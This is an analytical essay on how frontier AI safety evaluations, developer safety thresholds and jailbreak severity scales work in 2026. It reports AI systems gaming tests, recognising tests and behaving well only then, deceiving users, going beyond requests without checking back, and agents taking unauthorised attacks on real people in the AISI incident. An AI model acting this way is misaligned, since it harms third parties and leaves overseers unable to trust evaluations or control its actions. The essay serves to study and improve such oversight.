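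Too much tuning causes the opposite error, so evaluators keep practice and test questions apart. NAAIMES suggests dividing the questions into three groups: perhaps two to five for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final run. These percentages are rules of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set of questions could tune on a smaller share.

Leaked test questions generally push scores up. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is on a test of good behaviour, where the danger goes unnoticed. A developer therefore has more reason to look for leaks in the first kind of test. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good.

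Models can also get high scores by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting a cheated task as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the task without cheating if it had tried.

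Cheating invalidates a measurement of a model's ability, but it is also direct evidence about the model's behaviour. A report that gives one corrected score without the cheating rate therefore omits a safety finding. The rate should be interpreted carefully, since METR thinks the evaluator's own prompts can affect it.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise a test, but a model may learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. If it then behaves well only during tests, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves with real users.

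Evaluators can look for signs of this in what a model writes while it works, which sometimes includes remarks that the situation looks like a test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report these remarks with the results and discuss how they might affect validity. It adds that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem, though access to the model's internal workings may help. Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

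An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided unusually direct evidence on this question. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a real software project.

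In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario and varied what the model was told. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the scenario was an exercise, although it may not have believed that the target was real.

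Testing whether a model knows that an action is wrong is a poor substitute for testing whether it takes that action. When the institute asked Mythos 5 separately about attacking, the model often said that this would be harmful, but it attacked anyway in the replay. A questionnaire on ethics might therefore have given it a good mark. Ren and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in 2024, when more capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge but worse on some tests of behaviour.

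Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also mentioned being tested more often. They may be safer, or they may be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, and the attack rate alone cannot show which. Researchers could compare runs in which the model's output mentions a test with runs in which it does not. If attacks are equally rare in both, it becomes more likely that the newer models are safer, though they could still be recognising tests without mentioning them.

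In a different kind of experiment, OpenAI changed what GPT-6.1 Sol understood the test to be about. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that telling a model what a safety test is checking can move its score by 74 points. A change that large means that much of the score reflected how the model interpreted its task. Two evaluators who word the instructions differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so a report should include the exact instructions.

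### What a clean record proves

Tests for rare and serious failures often find none, and it is easy to read too much into a result of 0%. Let *p* be the true chance that the model fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually report the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, and call it the 95% upper bound:

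(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails in 1% of runs would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. A model that fails in one run in a thousand would pass all 300 about 74% of the time, and with a million uses a day it would fail about a thousand times a day. It takes about 30,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

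All this assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs of the same scenario are not. If a model handles a scenario safely once, it will probably do so again, and the tenth run adds little to the first. The usual correction replaces the number of runs with a smaller effective number:

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

*m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) is how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

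Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of an Anthropic coding tool. In the test, 72 attack scenarios were run ten times each, with a success rate of 0.00%. An outside researcher's new attack later succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small sample of attempts. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the tested attacks' true success rate would be 0.4%. If the correlation between repeats of a scenario (ρ) were 0.5, the effective number of runs would be about 131 and the bound would be 2.3%. If repeats always turned out the same way, only the 72 scenarios would count, and the bound would be about 4%. The results are not enough to determine which bound is right, because estimating ρ requires some successful attacks and there were none.

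Even the most cautious of these bounds is far below 60%. But the formula holds only if the tested attacks are a random sample of all the attacks the tool will ever face, and real attackers look for whatever the testers missed. A clean result on a fixed list of attacks is therefore good evidence that the tool resists those attacks, but fairly weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

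The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises 80% of its test runs and always behaves well in those, only 60 of 300 clean runs are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 1% to 5%.

An evaluator limited to 720 runs will usually learn more about rare failures from 720 different scenarios than from 72 repeated ten times. Repeats show how consistently the model behaves within a scenario. NIST has published a statistical method, based on generalised linear mixed models, that can account for variation both within and between scenarios. When NIST applied it to the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, the method in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Most published safety scores would look less impressive with an accurate margin of error, which may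 be one reason it is left out.

### What good practice now requires

Two guides from 2026 set out current practice, and they cover different parts of the field. The international network's July guide, written for third-party evaluators, deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, covers behaviour and draws on the company's experience of testing its own models. An evaluator who followed only the network's guide could establish that a model can do harm without finding out whether it would, while one who followed only Anthropic's might certify that a model behaves well when nobody had measured its abilities.

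For Anthropic, the basic question of a safety evaluation is "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The evaluation should also account for how severe the harm would be. Some test requests are openly harmful, such as asking for ways to hurt oneself. Others are innocent but risky, such as asking for the right dose of a drug. A test that uses the second kind of request cannot just reward refusals, because someone who needs the correct dose may come to harm without it. Somebody has to decide what the right answer is, so the score depends partly on that person's judgement. Tests of ability depend less on judgement, since it is easy to check, for example, whether a program runs.

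Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. Readers can interpret any developer's announcement, or a place on a public leaderboard, the same way.

NAAIMES is more specific about procedure. Evaluators should define what they want to measure, state what they are leaving out, and justify their choice of tasks and metrics. They should measure separate skills separately and choose a summary that fits the purpose, for example the average score for typical performance but worst-case figures for risk. They should also report a margin of error and state whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

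The guide also describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write, review and approve their planned experiments, and a draft of the results report, before they start working with the model. This makes it harder to try several metrics and publish the most convenient one.

Both guides are voluntary, and following all of this advice is expensive. NAAIMES does not say which steps an evaluator with little money or staff should prioritize. Some steps cost very little, so even a small evaluator can write down what a test is supposed to measure, state what it leaves out, and report how many different scenarios a score of zero is based on.

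## Do published thresholds change decisions?

Even a valid test doesn't reduce risk if the developer carries on as planned after a bad result. Developers publish thresholds to commit in advance to acting on bad results. In the formula *s* × *a*, a good threshold raises *a*, the chance that a flag leads to an effective response.

### What makes a threshold binding

A binding threshold combines a measurable trigger, a named consequence, a named decision-maker and a cost for ignoring it.

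The developer has to set the trigger before testing starts, for the same reason that careful evaluators preregister their experiments. People who have seen a result and have a launch date to meet can usually interpret "severe" so that the model falls just short of it.

The safeguards that a threshold triggers need a measurable standard too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend pairing each indicator of danger with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. Once a model reaches a set level of danger, its safeguards must reach a set level of strength. A promise to add "appropriate" safeguards doesn't specify that level. None of the twelve developers in their study had specified it with a figure, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

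Naming the decision-maker gives staff and outsiders somebody to hold responsible. At OpenAI, leadership makes the final decisions and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy. In both companies, the people who decide also have a product to ship, so it matters what they would lose by ignoring the threshold.

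A company that breaks its own framework might face a fine, a lawsuit or a public complaint from employees. Under California's SB 53, the fine for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such penalties can backfire by giving a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are the hardest to break.

Google DeepMind's framework shows how much the wording matters. In version 2.0, one threshold for models that speed up AI research referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, the company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Someone with the right data could check the older wording, but the newer one has neither a number nor a baseline. Stelling and colleagues quote many other examples:

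| Developer | Wording | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Several | "meaningful uplift" for an attacker | Nothing, until somebody defines "meaningful" |
| Meta | Safeguards that reduce risk to "moderate levels" | Nothing, for the same reason |
| xAI | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | The size of the harm, but not how likely it has to be |
| OpenAI | A "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Most of it, given the company's data |

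Outsiders can also use numerical thresholds to compare companies. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, while the OpenAI threshold in the table is roughly a fivefold increase. A company whose pace of progress tripled would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic has made a reasonable case against fixed tests. In October 2024, it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's reasons, which were that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests change often. This approach could also be stricter than fixed tests, because an unclear result counts against the model. But it works only if whoever judges the argument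 is willing to reject it, and at Anthropic the company's own executives make the final decision.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, first published their study in December 2025. They derived 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores.

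Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more without devising new commitments. This is clearest in governance, where the best commitments combined would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis, even the best commitments combined would have scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

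The scores that bear most directly on whether a threshold binds were:

| Part of a binding threshold | Result for the twelve developers |
|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Eight scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds |
| Named consequence | None scored above 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short |
| Named decision-maker | Ten scored 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead |
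| Independent check | Seven scored 0% for internal audit, and all twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings |

Developers had written down who decides much more carefully than what would force a decision.

In the study, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for external audit because it promised one every year. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual outside review, but it limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer can therefore check whether Anthropic ran its tests and sent the reports to the right people, but not whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

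Anthropic could still score 75% because the study measures whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A developer could set its thresholds far too high and still score well. The study also doesn't measure whether companies keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model's properties and test results, despite committing to share such results. Indexes that cover more than the frameworks can rank companies differently. The AI Safety Index, for example, places Google DeepMind above Meta.

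The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. It keeps the limit on the annual review almost word for word, but adds a different kind of outside review, in which experts read a nearly unredacted version of the company's risk report, assess its reasoning and publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality.

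This review is an improvement because it covers substance. But it is mandatory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers.

### Promises to pause

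The same rewrite, version 3.0 in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's best-known commitment, which was to pause training if safety work fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. In the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that safety promises from any AI company are worthless.

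Anthropic (2026) defended the change partly by arguing that the old thresholds fitted the evidence badly. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

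Ambiguous test results are a better reason to improve the thresholds than to weaken what a company must do when a model crosses one. By its own account, Anthropic added the required safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and it says the old policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The ambiguous results mainly weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.

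Competition is a stronger reason. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, they set the pace of development and it loses influence over safety. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Every developer can argue that most of the danger would remain if it stopped. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each would be right, yet together they would add about five points. When companies' standards depend on what their competitors do, one company weakening its safeguards can also allow the rest to weaken theirs.

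Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than many people remember. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in version 2.2 that let the company consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the AI research threshold and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures.

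Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic gives this situation as its main reason for the change, and it is also when commercial pressure to release would be greatest. The company says it is still free to pause. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

Other developers have made similar changes with less explanation. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to weigh the risk a model adds against the risk competitors' models already pose. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds.

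### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI came closest to following a published threshold with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Before the release, it also added closer monitoring and an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

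OpenAI released Astra in early September, limiting its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The threshold seems to have changed both the schedule and the product. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the critical level, but it is harder to say whether it kept that commitment. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and some larger runs for longer, but it attributes the two-week pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and not to Astra's test results.

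#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with the next version, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision had a commercial cost, because the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier.

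This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a finished model because of how it behaves, but weaker evidence that published thresholds work, because frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how it behaves. Measures against loss of control, the area closest to Astra's faults, had a median score of 6% in the study.

OpenAI may well have set the threshold before it tested the model, since it says it tightened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident. Jain's explanation did not include the model's score or the score it needed, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether a similar result would stop the next model.

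#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

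Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required this restriction. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not hacking, and the changelog does not mention removing a hacking threshold since April. The case shows that a company can make a costly safety decision without a published threshold, but also that Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking its own policy. In June, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders cannot check what standard those safeguards had to meet, because the policy set none for hacking.

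#### Anthropic's AI research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told potential investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Meeting the threshold requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the company "observe or expect" double the normal pace of AI progress, where automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If normal progress multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

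Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the company's share prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. That is a good argument for letting forecasts trigger a threshold, since a company that waits for proof may act too late.

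Forecasts are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because it risks being sued if it misleads investors, but claiming that AI is speeding up its research may make its shares more attractive.

In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.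 These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a cautious developer would act some way below the threshold.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company plans to keep central logs of its AI development, do ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also plans to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached a version of the jailbreak goal, for chemical and biological weapons, in October, before it declared the threshold met. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of the declaration.

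It is unclear whether any existing model has crossed the threshold. The day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have crossed it. That statement is compatible with the declaration, but the policy links outside review to the threshold in one passage and to a model that has crossed it in another, so readers cannot be sure which duties now apply.

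#### The decisions nobody sees

Outsiders cannot estimate *a* from these cases without knowing how often a test flagged a serious danger and what the developer did each time. OpenAI's record is perfect if the model it shelved was the only one that failed its alignment tests, but if ten failed and it released the other nine, *a* is at most 10%. The public hears about a shelved model, but may never learn of a bad result that executives explained away. Developers could fix this by publishing every threshold decision, including decisions that a model fell just below the threshold.

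### Learning or retreat?

A developer that wrote its thresholds for the chatbots of 2023 should revise them at some point. A revision is more likely to reflect learning if the developer explains what it discovered and the new thresholds would catch at least as much danger as the old ones. It looks more like a retreat if the developer raises a threshold as a model approaches it.

Some revisions are hard to classify. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its first policy to the letter. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, a delay people could see only because the original rule was precise. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. It reasonably explained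 that the short interval encouraged rushed work and that nobody could predict the right margin with confidence, but both changes also made the policy easier to obey.

Anthropic revised its policy again on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks its models may already have crossed the AI research threshold. The company clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress level or slowed it. This makes the threshold harder to meet, and the timing looks bad. On balance, though, the change looks more like Anthropic improving its policy as it learned than backing away from it. Anthropic published its reasoning, which fits the threshold's purpose of catching self-reinforcing progress, and it declared the threshold met four months later.

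Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" is harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for it, and the new wording is less testable than the old. The company may have had a good reason, or stricter internal rules, but readers can't tell from the two versions.

A developer could settle many of these arguments by applying both the old and new thresholds to its next model and publishing the results. Readers would then know whether the revision changed the decision.

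## How do shared scores turn findings into grades?

A developer's thresholds cover only its own models and rarely determine how serious a particular finding is. If an outside researcher gets past a model's safeguards, the researcher, the developer and the government may each describe the danger differently. Shared scores give them a common scale. Some rate a single finding against a rubric, some rank models by how well they resist attacks, and some collect experts' grades for whole companies.

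### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In summer 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It was bringing back its model Claude Fable 5 at the time, after a brief government-ordered suspension. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

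Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Fable 5's filters sort hacking-related requests into four categories, from prohibited ones, such as building ransomware, to benign ones, such as fixing a known bug. The two categories in between cover requests that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic also sets the filters to block some probably harmless requests to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. A jailbreak may therefore unlock something trivial, so the number of jailbreaks people find is a poor measure of danger.

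The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused; 0 for no gain |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
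| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Higher when the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | Full marks if it is public; 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak might need a very skilled prompter and still produce something that would impress a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the few working answers out of many still needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply.

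An assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is "informational", or CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor scores the other three axes, adds up all four scores and converts the total into a level. The levels above CJS-0 are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

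The assessor can then raise the level but cannot lower it. They might raise it because a single output is so dangerous that it needs its own response, such as one that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that is still unfixed.

#### The Log4Shell example

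Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw, either that month or today. In December 2021, the jailbreak would be serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, although the model's output is the same.

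Suppose, with made-up scores, that an assessor in 2021 gave the jailbreak 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability, a total of 10. An assessor today would give it 0 for capability gain and stop there, so the other six points would not count.

A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10.0 it received in 2021. For jailbreaks, it makes more sense to use a baseline that changes with what attackers can already do. A developer that blocked everything a free scanner can do would hinder defenders without slowing attackers much. As SecurityBrief UK describes the draft, a severe jailbreak must go beyond what is already widely available, or substantially reduce the expertise, time or resources a harmful task needs.

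#### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

The Forum's backing could make a common scale much more widely used. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. At least four of them worked on the draft. But the Chinese developers are not members, and neither is xAI, whose Grok models have some of the weakest safeguards among leading models. An industry scale may therefore spread fastest among the companies that already take jailbreaks most seriously.

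### What the record of CVSS suggests

Security teams have used CVSS, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, for about two decades. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns it. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many security flaws in AI systems, but that safety problems need an approach specific to each customer. For instance, a wrong answer about drug doses matters much more in a hospital's chatbot than in a video game.

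#### Adding up the axes

The scores on each CJS axis are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may finish one second or one minute behind the winner. An assessor who adds the scores assumes that one more point for discoverability matters as much as one more point for capability gain.

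This could be reasonable if the scores behave like logarithms. A jailbreak's expected harm is roughly a product:

harm ≈ gain per attack × number of possible targets × chance that someone uses it

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If every point on every axis tripled the harm, adding the points would be correct, and a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as harmful. The product also explains why the scale needs a special rule for zero capability gain. Without a gain there is no added harm, however easy the jailbreak is to use, and adding ordinary scores cannot give that result.

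Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but it defines the axes in words, and we would need data on real attacks to show that all the points are worth the same. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A public jailbreak that gave novices a little help with almost anything might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on every other axis, for a total of 13. A secret jailbreak that reliably found critical flaws in one kind of industrial software might score 4 for capability gain and 1, 4 and 0 on the other axes, for a total of 9. Many security experts would worry more about the second jailbreak. The assessor could raise the second jailbreak's level but could not lower the first's.

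*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that FIRST had not justified a formula that did arithmetic on ordinal categories. FIRST changed its method for CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023. It sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare how severe the groups were, and derived the scores from those comparisons. Developers of a jailbreak scale could also ask experts to compare cases, perhaps a few dozen invented ones, and check whether the scale's sums put them in the same order.

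#### Whether assessors agree

A shared score is useful only if different people would give the same finding roughly the same score, and CVSS users often don't. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, who rated parts of common flaws inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% changed their severity ratings. Most of those surveyed knew about the system's problems but still found it useful.

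Assessors will probably agree less about jailbreaks, at least at first. Many CVSS questions are fairly concrete, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the target system. Judging whether a model "significantly accelerates" an expert is much harder, and two assessors may have different experts in mind.

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, is trying to reduce this kind of disagreement in jailbreak testing by starting with a detailed taxonomy, so that everyone labels the same attack the same way. A taxonomy should help with breadth, since assessors could count the types of task a jailbreak works on. It helps less with capability gain, which depends on what attackers could already do. A simple check would be to give assessors at several companies the same twenty findings and publish how far apart their scores were.

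#### From severity to action

Security teams also learned that a severe flaw is not always urgent, because attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws. FIRST therefore runs a second system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a decision tree that leads to an action, such as monitoring a flaw or fixing it as soon as possible.

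The CJS scale already partly accounts for likelihood, through discoverability and ease of weaponization. It would do more to raise *a*, the chance that a flag leads to an effective response, if developers also committed to a response time for each level. Without a deadline, a developer can take as long as it likes to respond, even to a "critical" rating.

### Who chooses the baseline?

Capability gain is the most important axis because a zero there ends the assessment. It also depends more than any other axis on a judgement about the rest of the world.

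The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recognises that hacking ability that counts as advanced today may become commonplace. If assessors compare each model with whatever is available at the time, severity scores can stay low while the total danger grows. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and leaves open whether the baseline should be fixed or moving. If ten successive models each made attackers 10% more effective than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but attackers would end up about 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰).

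The baseline can also depend on competitors' weak safeguards. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with public hacking tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". If another company's model can do the same job and is easy to jailbreak, an attacker arguably has that help already, so an assessor could give a Fable 5 jailbreak a low score for capability gain. That is a fair measure of the harm that one jailbreak adds, but if every developer reasoned this way, the weakest safeguards in the industry would lower everyone's severity ratings and reduce the pressure to fix jailbreaks.

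Assessors could avoid much of this by publishing two ratings, one against today's tools and one against those available on a fixed date. The current rating would help a developer decide what to fix first, and the fixed one would show whether the overall danger was growing. At a minimum, a published rating should list the tools and models that the assessor treated as already available.

Developers also have an interest in the answer. Researchers who find a jailbreak in Fable 5 submit it to Anthropic, which reviews reports about its own product. Gleave and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to researchers but contest the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards and do not guarantee to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and so has unusually good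 access to those developers.

The rule against lowering a level gives less protection than it seems to, because a developer who can't override the total can still give a 1 where someone else would give a 2, or decide that attackers already had equivalent tools and stop at zero. An independent second assessor would protect better, especially if both assessors published their scores on each axis.

### Ranking models by the cost of breaking them

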